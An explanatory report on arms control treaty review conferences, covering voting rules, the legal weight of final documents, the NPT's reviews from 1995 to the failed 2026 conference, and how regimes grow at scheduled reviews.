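# Treaty review conferences and the growth of arms control and safety regimes

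## What a review conference is and what it can change

A review conference is a scheduled meeting, usually held every five years, at which the members of a treaty assess how it is working and try to agree on further steps. Four of the main arms control treaties have them: the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, which limits nuclear weapons to five recognised states and commits its members to pursue disarmament; the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972; the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993; and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, a framework to which members attach separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty on civil power reactors, has a related arrangement in which governments question one another's national reports every three years.

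Some review conferences added to a treaty, for example by agreeing on how to read an unclear clause or by creating a small secretariat. Many produced nothing because one state withheld its consent. This record matters to anyone designing a new regime, especially to anyone asking whether a modest international body for AI with a narrow mandate could gain duties and powers at scheduled reviews. We call these reviews growth points because members can use them to add to a regime without founding a new one.

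### From the treaty clause to the final document

The work starts well before the conference opens. Under the NPT, a Preparatory Committee of the members meets for two weeks in each of the three preceding years, and the conference then runs for four weeks at UN headquarters in New York, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. BWC preparation has been much shorter. Its preparatory committee traditionally met for a few days and dealt with procedure, including dates, the agenda, draft rules and background papers. In 2016 members added a five-day session on substance, and governments had filed 39 working papers by the time it met. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review*, a guide for diplomats, quote a long-time observer who called it the most productive preparatory session they had attended, partly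 because delegations did not yet have a text to negotiate.

A conference opens with a general debate, in which governments state their positions, and then moves into committees. The NPT has three main committees with smaller subsidiary bodies. The BWC has a Committee of the Whole, which goes through the convention article by article, and a Drafting Committee, which edits the text. These committees can only make recommendations to the plenary, the full meeting of members, which makes the decisions. The president, who chairs the plenary, may ask individual diplomats to seek agreement on single issues.

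The text develops through successive drafts. A committee chair circulates one, delegations object, and the chair circulates another. *2010 NPT Review Conference*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows these meetings, lists a draft that the chair of the first main committee issued on 14 May 2010 and revised on 20 and 24 May. It also lists a subsidiary body's revisions to an action plan on 19 and 21 May. After the 24 May revision, four days remained to combine the committees' papers into one document before the conference closed on 28 May. At NPT conferences, the president formally submits the last version on the final day, which leaves very little time to change it if a government objects.

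A review conference produces a final document, if it produces anything. The core of the document is the final declaration, in which the members review the treaty article by article and record their conclusions. Since 2002, BWC members have added a separate part with decisions for the next five years. They first did so because that year's conference could not agree on the article-by-article review, but they have kept the part, and diplomats now count it as a mark of success. These texts can be long; the final declaration of the 2008 CWC review has 149 paragraphs.

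### Review clauses and voting rules

| Treaty and clause | What the clause provides | Vote on substance | Practice at reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article VIII.3 | One conference five years after entry into force, then more at five-year intervals if members so decide | Possible once efforts at consensus fail and 48 hours pass; needs two-thirds of those voting and a majority of the states taking part | Consensus |
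| BWC, Article XII | One conference after five years, or sooner if a majority asks | Possible once efforts at consensus fail and 48 hours pass | Consensus |
| CWC, Article VIII.22 | Special sessions after the fifth and tenth years, then every five years unless members decide otherwise | Possible after 24 hours; needs two-thirds of those voting | Consensus on the review text; votes at other sessions |
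| CCW, Article 8 | No fixed cycle; after ten years without a conference, any party can ask for one | Article 8 names no majority | Consensus |

CWC reviews continue unless members decide to stop them, whereas the NPT and BWC guarantee only one conference and leave any others to later decisions. In practice, all three treaties now have regular reviews. NPT members agreed in 1995 to continue their five-year cycle, and BWC members decided in 2011 to hold reviews at least every five years. CCW members have set dates one conference at a time. Their 2001 Review Conference called for the next one by 2006, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the seventh for 2026.

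A deadlocked conference can still schedule the next review cycle. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, members of the NPT did this on the last morning of their 2026 conference, setting dates for a cycle that ends in New York in 2031. Later that morning, the president announced that there was no consensus on the final document.

The table understates one difference in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), whose review is a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, the decision-making body that meets every year. A government whose proposal fails at a review can bring it back the following year, or seek a special session with the support of one third of the members. BWC members have no permanent organization behind them, so they depend far more on their five-yearly meeting. Article XII of the BWC also requires their reviews to take account of new science, but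 Revill and colleagues judge that members have never done this systematically.

Three of the four treaties offer a way to get past a lone objector, but members have not used it to adopt a review text, partly because of timing. Under rule 28 of the BWC rules, a vote can come only when "all efforts to achieve consensus have been exhausted", and the president must then wait 48 hours while trying again to reach consensus. Revill and colleagues point out that a president is unlikely to have exhausted those efforts before the final day, when fewer than 48 hours remain. Most of the people they interviewed about voting also thought it risky because it could split the membership. Nicholas Sims, a historian of the convention, disagreed and favoured a vote where nothing else would bring progress. NPT members did not vote even on the 1995 extension of the treaty, which needed only a simple majority of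 the parties.

The Biological Weapons Convention rules posted by the Federation of American Scientists let any delegate appeal against a procedural ruling by the president, and the conference votes on the appeal immediately. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have also voted on matters of substance at their annual sessions. The Trench's *OPCW*, an account of the 2021 session, records a vote on the use of aerosolised nerve-acting chemicals in law enforcement.

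In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), the UN officials Ebo and Prizeman describe consensus as the absence of formal objection, so a state that "joins consensus" may still dislike half the text. It can put its reservations on the record. Some states have recently gone further and dissociated themselves from particular paragraphs while letting the rest through, as the United States did in July 2025 with four paragraphs of a UN report on digital security. The drawback of consensus is that one government can stop everything, and Mexico told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2024 that consensus had become a veto.

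Voting would remove the veto, but it's doubtful that this would achieve much. An outvoted state's treaty obligations would stay the same, and in arms control the likely dissenter is often a military power whose cooperation the measure is meant to secure.

### Amendment, and five lighter or heavier additions

Changing a treaty's text usually takes more than a conference. The International Law Commission (2022), a UN body of legal experts, notes that most amendments need ratification, meaning that each state approves the change through its own constitutional procedure. Some treaties have a faster process for technical annexes, where a change takes effect for every member that does not object or opt out. The thresholds for amendments can be high. An NPT amendment needs approval from a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the board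 of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A BWC amendment takes effect once a majority of the members accept it, but only for those that accept it, according to a summary of Article XI by NTI, a Washington non-profit. The CWC reserves amendments for a separate Amendment Conference.

The CCW is the exception among the four, because a review conference there can itself adopt amendments and new protocols. Ratification still follows.

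A conference can do a good deal on its own authority without amending the treaty. The possible additions fall into five kinds, listed below from lightest to heaviest.

1. An agreed understanding is a statement of how the members read a provision. The BWC's 1991 review, for example, specified that the ban covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as to humans. No new duty appears on paper, but a government that wanted to argue for a narrower ban has lost ground.

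2. A political commitment or reporting duty is a promise to do something that the treaty does not require. BWC members created confidence-building measures in 1986, annual declarations on matters such as laboratories and outbreaks. A state that files nothing lets the others down without breaching the convention.

3. A negotiating mandate instructs a group to study a subject or draft rules and to report back. The 2022 BWC review set up a working group on these terms. Under the mandate, which the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces, the group must adopt its report by consensus and send it to the next review conference, or to an earlier special conference if members ask for one. The mandate therefore needs consensus in the group, and its product then needs a further decision.

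4. A new body has staff who work between meetings. The standard example is the BWC's Implementation Support Unit, created in 2006, with three people in 2021. Its existence depends on renewal: Revill and colleagues warn that if members fail to agree on its mandate, the unit simply ceases to exist.

5. New binding law means a protocol or an amendment. CCW members adopted a stricter protocol on mines at their first review, in May 1996. At the second, in 2001, they decided to extend the convention to armed conflicts within a single country, as the text in the Austrian Parliament's *Amendment to Article 1 of the Convention* shows. Such law binds only the states that go on to ratify it.

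Weight means how hard it is for a member to ignore an addition once it is made. The ranking is rough, because a precise interpretation of a central prohibition can matter more than a weak protocol that few states ratify. A secretariat that member states must keep renewing is also, in one respect, more fragile than an old understanding that nobody has reopened.

### When a final document counts in law

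Article 31(3)(a) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers how states make and interpret treaties, requires an interpreter to take into account any later agreement between the parties on what the treaty means. Lawyers call this a subsequent agreement. In 2018 the International Law Commission completed a set of conclusions on treaty interpretation, and conclusion 11 addresses whether a review conference's final document qualifies as one.

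Conclusion 11 applies to meetings where the parties review or implement a treaty, except when they act as an organ of an international organization. It covers NPT and BWC reviews and, by the same logic, CCW reviews. CWC reviews are excluded because they are held by the Conference of the States Parties, an organ of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the Commission treats such organs separately.

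A review conference's decision counts as a subsequent agreement to the extent that it expresses agreement in substance among the parties about what the treaty means, whatever the decision's title and however they adopted it. Much of a typical final document doesn't qualify because it isn't about the treaty's meaning. For instance, a list of practical options for carrying out a treaty does not by itself interpret it, although the parties have implicitly accepted that the options are compatible with it.

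Adoption by consensus does not prove that all the parties agree on the substance of a decision. The International Law Commission gives an example from the biodiversity convention. In 2002 the president of the convention's conference declared a set of principles on invasive species adopted while Australia maintained a formal objection. Asked about the episode, the UN's Legal Counsel advised that a state may even join a consensus and still reject the substance of the text. The Commission concludes that if any party rejects the substance, there is no agreement of all the parties under Article 31(3), and the decision can serve only as a lesser aid to interpretation. In doubtful cases the interpreter has to look at how specific the wording is, what purpose it served and whether the parties then applied the treaty in that way.

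The BWC's understandings meet this test well. Members adopted them by consensus, addressed them to particular articles, and in the 1991 case stated plainly what the ban covers. Even so, a subsequent agreement does not bind as the treaty does. An interpreter weighs it alongside other factors, such as the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose of the treaty. It has practical force because good faith normally prevents a single state from dropping a common reading after others have come to rely on it, although the parties can together replace that reading with a new one.

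There are reasonable arguments for the contrary view, that such texts bind only politically. Review conferences have no general power to make binding decisions, and parliaments do not approve their final documents. Delegates are also under pressure to produce something. BASIC's *The False Binary* (2026), a briefing from a London think tank, quotes the chair of the NPT's 2025 preparatory session as saying that members could not afford a conference without an outcome document. Wording that a government accepts at the last minute to save a meeting is poor evidence of what it believes the law is, and governments would presumably concede less if they expected to be held to every sentence. Russia made a similar point about a different kind of text in 2024, when it called the UN's Pact for the Future simply a declaration that created no new obligations.

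The International Law Commission partly agrees, accepting in its commentary that parties often intend no particular legal effect. But it rejects the inference that a text must be legally irrelevant because the conference had no power to bind. A 2014 International Court of Justice ruling on Japanese whaling supports the Commission on this point. The court held that the whaling commission's recommendations were not binding but could still bear on interpretation when members had adopted them by consensus or unanimously. The International Law Commission's own conclusions are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) took note of them and encouraged their circulation. According to the Commission's records, one member, Rajput, thought later agreements should not receive undue emphasis.

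The Commission has the better argument on the narrow point, but the political view fits most of what a final document contains. Government lawyers have to take account of a sentence that fixes the meaning of a treaty term. A pledge to take disarmament steps by the next conference, however, is a promise about conduct, and it lasts only as long as governments choose to honour it. Ebo and Prizeman report that NPT parties now treat a significant share of the disarmament language they once agreed as out of date or no longer acceptable.

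## The nuclear treaty's productive reviews, 1995 to 2010

NPT members held four reviews before 1995 and agreed on a final declaration at two of them, in 1975 and 1985. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* traces the failures of 1980 and 1990 to the same dispute over Article VI, in which members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. States without nuclear weapons thought the nuclear powers had done too little, and in 1990 the sharpest disagreement was over a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. The 1985 conference nearly failed too, but members saved it by moving the worst disputes out of the declaration. Non-aligned states agreed not to force votes on a test moratorium and an arms freeze, and in return the conference printed their draft resolutions after the declaration.

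Members achieved more at three of the next four conferences, in 1995, 2000 and 2010. In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons also had a source of bargaining power that they have not had since.

### How the treaty became permanent

The NPT's negotiators gave it a first term of 25 years, which began in 1970. *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco's history of the treaty's extension, attributes the limit mainly to America's European allies. Washington and Moscow had wanted a treaty without an end date. West German officials feared that it would hold back their industry, and Italy proposed a fixed term with an easy exit at the end. The Swiss government argued that states without nuclear weapons could not commit themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers made no progress on arms limits. American officials had hoped to satisfy these critics with review conferences, where members could ask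 whether disarmament was progressing. This was not enough, and the final text included Article X.2, which required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of all the parties, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods.

By 1995 the Europeans had dropped their objections, and the resistance came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states. Many of its members preferred fixed terms because each renewal would be another chance to demand progress on disarmament. *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026), a memoir by a South African delegate, describes proposals ranging from a single five-year extension to a series of 25-year periods. In one version of the series, the treaty would roll over at the end of each period unless a majority voted to stop it. Another version required a majority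 vote for each renewal.

Supporters of indefinite extension needed 90 votes, a majority of the treaty's 178 parties. Canada had gathered more than 100 sponsors for a draft decision in favour, whose names appear in the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Final Document* (1995). But du Preez doubts that all of them would have stood by their signatures. Many told his delegation privately that they had no instructions from home, and two advocacy groups that surveyed national statements found only 63 to 73 delegations in favour of unconditional extension. Because the outcome of a vote was uncertain, delegates argued for weeks over whether any ballot should be secret. They adopted the conference's rules of procedure only on 10 May, the day before the decision.

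Supporters of making the treaty permanent could probably have won a vote, but they badly wanted to avoid one, because the treaty would have lost authority if nearly half its members had voted against them. The doubters could therefore ask for concessions in return for not forcing a vote.

South Africa, which had dismantled its small arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991, proposed the terms for making the treaty permanent. According to du Preez, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki met senior officials in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April 1995 and rejected the fixed-term extension that his foreign minister preferred. He suggested pairing permanence with a set of principles that would carry moral weight without putting the treaty at risk, and two officials drafted the principles overnight. The foreign minister presented the idea in New York on 19 April. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka,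 then asked the South Africans for a first draft, and a group of about 25 delegations worked through 11 versions before agreeing on a text on 3 May.

On 11 May the conference adopted three decisions and a resolution, all without a vote.

- Decision 1 strengthened the review process. The preparatory sessions would take up substance as well as procedure, and members would use each review to "look forward as well as back".
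- Decision 2 set out 20 paragraphs of principles and objectives. On disarmament, members agreed on a short programme of action: a test-ban treaty no later than 1996, early negotiations to ban the production of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs), and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to cut their arsenals.
- Decision 3 declared that the treaty would continue indefinitely "as a majority exists" for that outcome.
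- The resolution called for a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Russia, Britain and the United States sponsored it in place of a draft by 14 Arab states, which the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, considers the stronger text. Arab governments maintain that this resolution was the reason they accepted permanence, according to UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference Adopts Resolution on Middle East*, a page by the UN's disarmament research institute.

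The clever wording of Decision 3 let governments that disliked indefinite extension concede that a majority favoured it without endorsing it themselves. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), written four months later, suggests this was perhaps the only way to extend the treaty without splitting its members.

The conference's regular review of how the treaty was working failed on 12 May. Several close American allies, including Canada, Australia and Japan, had by then joined the effort to get specific disarmament steps into the final declaration, but the nuclear powers refused. Other causes of the collapse included poor chairing and a shortage of time, since the senior diplomats had spent weeks in the president's private talks. But the treaty had become permanent the day before, and the nuclear powers could now turn down requests that they would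 have found awkward to refuse before the extension.

The other members' bargaining power worked only once, because it depended on the nuclear powers needing their agreement to extend the treaty indefinitely. After the 1995 decision granted that extension, the treaty continued whether or not a review succeeded. A dissatisfied state could still block a final document, which would cause the nuclear powers some embarrassment, or leave the treaty, which for most states would harm their own security more than anyone else's.

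Accounts differ on whether the trade was a bad one. *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a scholarly article on American policy in 1995, presents the outcome as a defeat for a large majority of states that the United States had outmanoeuvred. Du Preez, who was there, disagrees about his own country, South Africa. President Clinton and General Colin Powell both wrote to Nelson Mandela in February to ask for support, but du Preez found no evidence that the pressure had moved Mbeki. The legal position favours the harsher view. The chief American negotiator, Thomas Graham, told reporters on 11 May that the extension was legally binding while the other two decisions were binding only politically. Indonesia's ambassador insisted that all three were equal parts of a package, and Iran's spoke of "conditional" extension. Yet the text of Decision 3 sets no conditions on the permanent extension. Its preamble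 emphasises the first two decisions and doesn't mention the Middle East resolution.

Du Preez concedes that permanence eroded the members' leverage, but he warns that under a 25-year rollover they would have had to agree on another period at the review held in 2022. He thinks that might have been impossible. He is probably too gloomy, because the 2022 conference failed for lack of consensus, while a renewal would presumably have needed only a majority. It is harder to dismiss his broader point that each renewal gives a treaty's weaker members leverage but also puts the treaty at risk.

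### Thirteen steps and sixty-four actions

The 2000 conference tested whether the reviews could produce results once the treaty no longer had an expiry date. According to the Arms Control Association's *2000 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2000), it opened with states without nuclear weapons criticising the United States in particular for failing to ratify the test-ban treaty and for its missile defence plans. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of middle powers formed in 1998 that included Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, South Africa and Sweden, found a way forward by negotiating privately with the five nuclear-weapon states. A Norwegian diplomat moderated the talks, and du Preez credits the American delegation with engaging seriously.

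They agreed on 13 practical steps, whose text is in the Acronym Institute's *NPT Review Conference 2000, Final Document (excerpts)* (2000). They fall roughly into these groups:

- Testing and new negotiations: early entry into force of the test-ban treaty, a moratorium on tests until then, a fissile material treaty within five years, and a body to deal with nuclear disarmament in the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva.
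- General commitments: the principle that arms reductions should be irreversible, a restatement of general and complete disarmament as the ultimate objective, and an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals.
- American and Russian business: the START II and START III agreements on long-range weapons, preservation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and completion of a three-way project with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programmes.
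- Conduct of the five nuclear-weapon states: unilateral cuts, more transparency, fewer short-range weapons, lower alert levels, a smaller role for nuclear weapons in their policies, the involvement of all five in disarmament, and international verification of military material they no longer needed.
- Accountability: regular reports by all members on disarmament, and better techniques for verifying it.

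The unequivocal undertaking was the most important gain. Article VI only obliges members to pursue negotiations, but the nuclear powers had now promised to eliminate their arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Finds Consensus, Issues Document* noted at the time that the text contained no time frame for disarmament. The steps that named particular agreements were the first to become outdated. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and START II never entered into force.

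After a 2005 conference that produced no final document, members tried again in 2010 with a longer and more orderly list of 64 numbered actions: 22 on disarmament, 24 on non-proliferation and 18 on nuclear energy. They also made a separate decision on the Middle East. Consensus covered only these conclusions and recommendations, not the review of past events, which a note in the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010) makes the responsibility of the president.

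Much of the 2010 plan renewed the promises of 2000. Under Action 5, the nuclear-weapon states were to speed up progress on familiar subjects, including stockpiles, short-range weapons, alert levels and the risk of accidental use. The new element was a deadline, as they had to report on this work to the preparatory meeting of 2014.

The members set up no body to check whether anyone carried out the plan, so outsiders did the checking. *The NPT Action Plan* (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson, 2015), a monitoring report for Reaching Critical Will, rated each of the 64 actions green, yellow or red, using public sources up to February 2015.

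| Part of the 2010 plan | Actions | Green: progress under way | Yellow: limited progress | Red: no concrete progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | 22 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Non-proliferation | 24 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Nuclear energy | 18 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| All | 64 | 28 | 21 | 15 |

After nearly five years, there had been no progress on half of the disarmament actions. The five nuclear powers had met several times on Action 5, but Gandenberger and colleagues found that the powers had concentrated on a glossary of nuclear terms, which was not in the plan.

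These scores come from a group that campaigns for disarmament, and a green light means only that states were working on an action, not that they had finished it. Many of the actions also use verbs such as "encourage" and "facilitate", which make failure hard to prove. On disarmament, though, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, reached much the same conclusion. Its *Implementation of the 2010 NPT Action Plan* (2013) called progress on that part of the plan "very limited" after three years. The better scores for non-proliferation should be discounted somewhat, because most of those actions involved governments continuing what they were already doing.

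### What became of three promises

Three commitments run through the texts of 1995, 2000 and 2010, and their fates differ.

The most successful of the 1995 commitments was the test-ban treaty. Members set a deadline of 1996, which France accepted under heavy pressure, and negotiators met it. Negotiations had begun before the 1995 conference, but the conference gave them a deadline that governments had publicly accepted. When India blocked consensus in the Conference on Disarmament, supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote in September 1996. The commitment on testing in the meantime was much weaker. Mexico had wanted a halt, but France and China diluted this to a pledge of "utmost restraint". Both continued testing after the conference, and China routinely told critics that it was exercising utmost restraint.

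The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, because that requires ratification by 44 named states. Members called for early ratification in 2000 and again in 2010, when states that had already ratified also undertook to promote the treaty (*2010 NPT Review Conference 64-Point Action Plan*, as published by the Australian foreign ministry, DFAT, 2010). In June 2026 nine of the required ratifications were still missing, including those of China, Russia and the United States (Kimball, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, 2026). A preparatory commission with its own staff already runs a working network of monitoring stations for the treaty. At the 2026 review most members fought to keep language supporting the treaty and its monitoring system, over strong American opposition.

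The Conference on Disarmament has never produced the fissile material treaty that NPT members have repeatedly asked it to negotiate. In 1995 they wanted negotiations to begin immediately, in 2000 they wanted them finished within five years, and in 2010 they asked again for an immediate start. The Conference works by consensus, so any member can veto a treaty. Its members include India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which has joined the NPT. Pakistan has been the most persistent objector.

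The broken promise that did the most harm to the reviews themselves concerned the Middle East zone. Little had come of the 1995 resolution, so in 2010 members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012. In December 2012 it became clear that the conference would not take place, and the organisers set no new date. Egypt's delegation walked out of the NPT's preparatory session in 2013, saying that it could not keep attending meetings and agreeing on outcomes that nobody carried out. Gandenberger and colleagues describe this as the first walkout in the treaty's history. The conference had still not met by the 2015 review, where the dispute over the zone helped to block the final document.

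States in the region have held annual talks on a zone since 2019, but under a UN General Assembly decision and without Israel. Just before the 2026 review, a contributor from a Russian research institute said in the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* that the 1995 resolution was still unimplemented.

A deadline evidently helped in one of these cases and not in the others, and the difference seems to be who had to act. Governments that were already negotiating could finish a test-ban text on time, and the General Assembly could adopt it over an objection. But nobody could force nine parliaments or governments to ratify it, or make Israel attend a conference about weapons it does not acknowledge having.

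### Inspection powers grew in Vienna

The most important addition to the nuclear regime in the 1990s came from outside the review conferences. Every NPT member without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check whether nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. Under the standard agreement, inspectors mostly checked the material that a government had declared. Iraq, an NPT member with such an agreement, ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. Inspectors learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

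The IAEA's secretariat and its Board of Governors carried out the repair work. The Board has 35 member states, meets several times a year and can decide by majority vote. Staff began drafting stronger measures in 1993, and in June 1995 the Board accepted the ones that existing agreements allowed. The rest needed new legal authority, so governments negotiated a standard text, the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that concludes a protocol based on this model must report on research, uranium mining and buildings at nuclear sites, even where it has no nuclear material. It must also admit inspectors at short notice and let them take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work.

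NPT members contributed to this through Decision 2, adopted a month before the Board accepted the first measures. They agreed that states should support the Board's decisions to strengthen safeguards and that the agency should become better at detecting undeclared activities. This helped politically, because governments that later resisted in Vienna had already accepted the aim in New York. But the 1995 conference could not have worked through technical details such as where an inspector may take a swab. It met for four weeks, had no inspectors and no authority over the Board, and the next conference would not meet until 2000.

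The Board's power was also limited because the Additional Protocol binds only states that choose to conclude one. Members of the NPT could have narrowed that gap by agreeing that the treaty now required the protocol, but in 2010 they only encouraged the remaining states to conclude one.

### The supply condition

The strongest evidence that the reviews were productive comes from nuclear trade. At the first conference, in 1975, some members complained that the treaty rewarded states for staying out. A non-member could buy a reactor and accept safeguards on that reactor alone, while an NPT member without nuclear weapons had to open all its nuclear activities to inspection. The remedy was to make full-scope safeguards, which cover all nuclear activities in the buying country, a condition of supply. Members disagreed in 1980 over whether suppliers already had such an obligation, and in 1985 some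 argued that they should have one. Members settled the matter in 1995 with paragraph 12 of Decision 2, which provides that new supply arrangements "should require, as a necessary precondition" both full-scope safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

At the time, the Acronym Institute thought this condition could cut off supplies to India, Pakistan and Israel, unless exporters claimed that their contracts predated the decision. Members agreed on the condition 20 years after the first complaint.

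The reviews should not get too much credit, for two reasons. First, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting countries coordinate their rules, had already adopted the same condition in 1992. In 1995, NPT members turned the group's policy into a standard that buyers also accepted and that covered China, an NPT member and exporter then outside the group. Second, the condition did not hold when a powerful supplier wanted an exception. Kimball and Rydell (2020) write in *The NPT in 1995* that many suppliers ignored it after the United States moved in 2005 to expand nuclear cooperation with India. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its own rule in 2008.

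NPT members had no means of stopping this. The paragraph uses the verb "should", so it is doubtful that it counts as a subsequent agreement on what the treaty requires, and the next review came two years after the exemption. Gandenberger and colleagues regard the resulting trade as a violation of the treaty's letter and spirit, and rate export controls among the few non-proliferation actions that had made no progress.

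Even so, the wording of a final document can affect later negotiations. In the test-ban talks, China wanted to keep the right to carry out nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as excavation. According to the Acronym Institute, it reportedly supported its case with favorable wording from old NPT declarations. A committee of the 1995 conference had rejected such explosions, but the conference never adopted a final declaration, so the committee's text was not an agreed conclusion and China was able to ignore it.

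## The nuclear treaty's three failed reviews, 2015 to 2026

NPT members last agreed on a final document in 2010. At each of the three review conferences since then, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, the open dispute at the end was over a passage on a regional conflict.

In 2015 the disputed passage proposed a conference that members had first promised for 2012, on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States blocked consensus over this proposal (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Supporters of the zone later turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can outvote an objector. In 2018 the Assembly set up annual regional talks on the zone. Six rounds had taken place by the end of 2025, according to *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), an angry account by a former IAEA official.

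The next conference took place in 2022, two years late because of the pandemic and a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The draft had 187 paragraphs reviewing the past and 102 on future steps, according to Elbahtimy's *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026). None of it was adopted, because Russia objected to references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had occupied.

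One clause can block a text of nearly 300 paragraphs because members negotiate the document as a package. A government that cares about disarmament accepts weak wording on it in return for something on nuclear energy or a regional issue, and no concession is final until members agree on the whole text. Removing the disputed clause doesn't necessarily help, since the states that wanted it may then object. The conference president faced this problem in 2026 over one sentence on Iran.

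### The drafts of 2026

The conference opened on 27 April 2026 in poor political conditions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking Iran again in late February 2026. On the first day, the American delegation objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of the conference's many vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

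The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to gain time by circulating a short text early. He issued the 13-page "Draft Zero" on 6 May, in the second week, while in 2022 there was no comparable draft until the last week. Four revisions followed, on 13 May, 17 May and the nights of 20 and 21 May, before the conference closed on 22 May. The first two stayed close to the original length. The third cut the operative paragraphs, which contain commitments, from 93 to 45, and the fourth was eight pages long.

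The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) quotes much of the first draft. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) and the United Nations' press account of the closing meeting, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), cover the later changes.

| Subject | Early drafts, 6 to 17 May | Third revision, 20 May | Final draft, 22 May |
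|---|---|---|---|
| American and Russian arsenals | At first, talks on a successor to New START; then voluntary respect for its limits | No mention | No mention |
| Humanitarian consequences | Of "any use" of nuclear weapons | Of "the use" of nuclear weapons | Of "nuclear war" |
| Human control and AI | Human control at all times; AI named as a risk from 13 May | Only "emerging technologies", as a topic for discussion | The same |
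| Allies that host or rely on others' nuclear weapons | At first, concern about new arrangements | A neutral note that members were discussing the subject | No mention |
| North Korea | At first, concern about its weapons programmes | A paragraph on denuclearisation | No mention |
| Ukraine's nuclear plants | Grave concern about their safety | The IAEA's five safety principles for Zaporizhzhia | General wording on nuclear facilities in war |
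| Iran | Unresolved inspection issues; at first, also the attacks on its facilities | A sentence that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons | The same sentence, in brackets |

The wording on AI concerned its use in nuclear command and control. Draft Zero would have had members call for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Several states thought this too weak, so the 13 May revision named AI among the risks, as the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* records. The Non-Aligned Movement, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea backed some version of the human-control language, and Cambodia added that no government could delegate a decision to use nuclear weapons to an automated system. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and the president removed it. The final draft does not mention AI or human control, only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with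 emerging technologies".

In *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, Sethi and Samudra (2026) infer from this that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. This may read too much into one country's objection, because Rauf reports that only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts.

The disarmament section changed the most. The 13 May revision had added "urgently" and "at an early date" in several places. France and Russia objected that this wording separated disarmament from its strategic context. In the next revision, members still urged the nuclear powers to keep their weapons at the lowest feasible alert levels and to conclude agreements on notification and data exchange. By 20 May the nuclear powers had only to "explore voluntary measures". The final draft called on them to hold a "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions",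 which was weaker than their existing obligation under Article VI of the treaty to negotiate in good faith.

Observers disagree on how the final draft treated earlier promises. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), issued on the closing day, describes the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 as reaffirmed. Rauf, who compared the last two versions paragraph by paragraph, found that members now only "recalled" them. Sethi and Samudra found the same verb used for the nuclear powers' 2000 promise to eliminate their arsenals. These closer readings are probably right. The difference matters in diplomatic drafting because recalling a promise acknowledges that it was made but, unlike reaffirming it, does not renew it.

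### The decision not to table the text

Only one paragraph of the final draft, paragraph 15, was in brackets, which usually mark text that members have not agreed on. It expressed concern about unresolved breaches of inspection agreements and emphasised that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on Iranian facilities.

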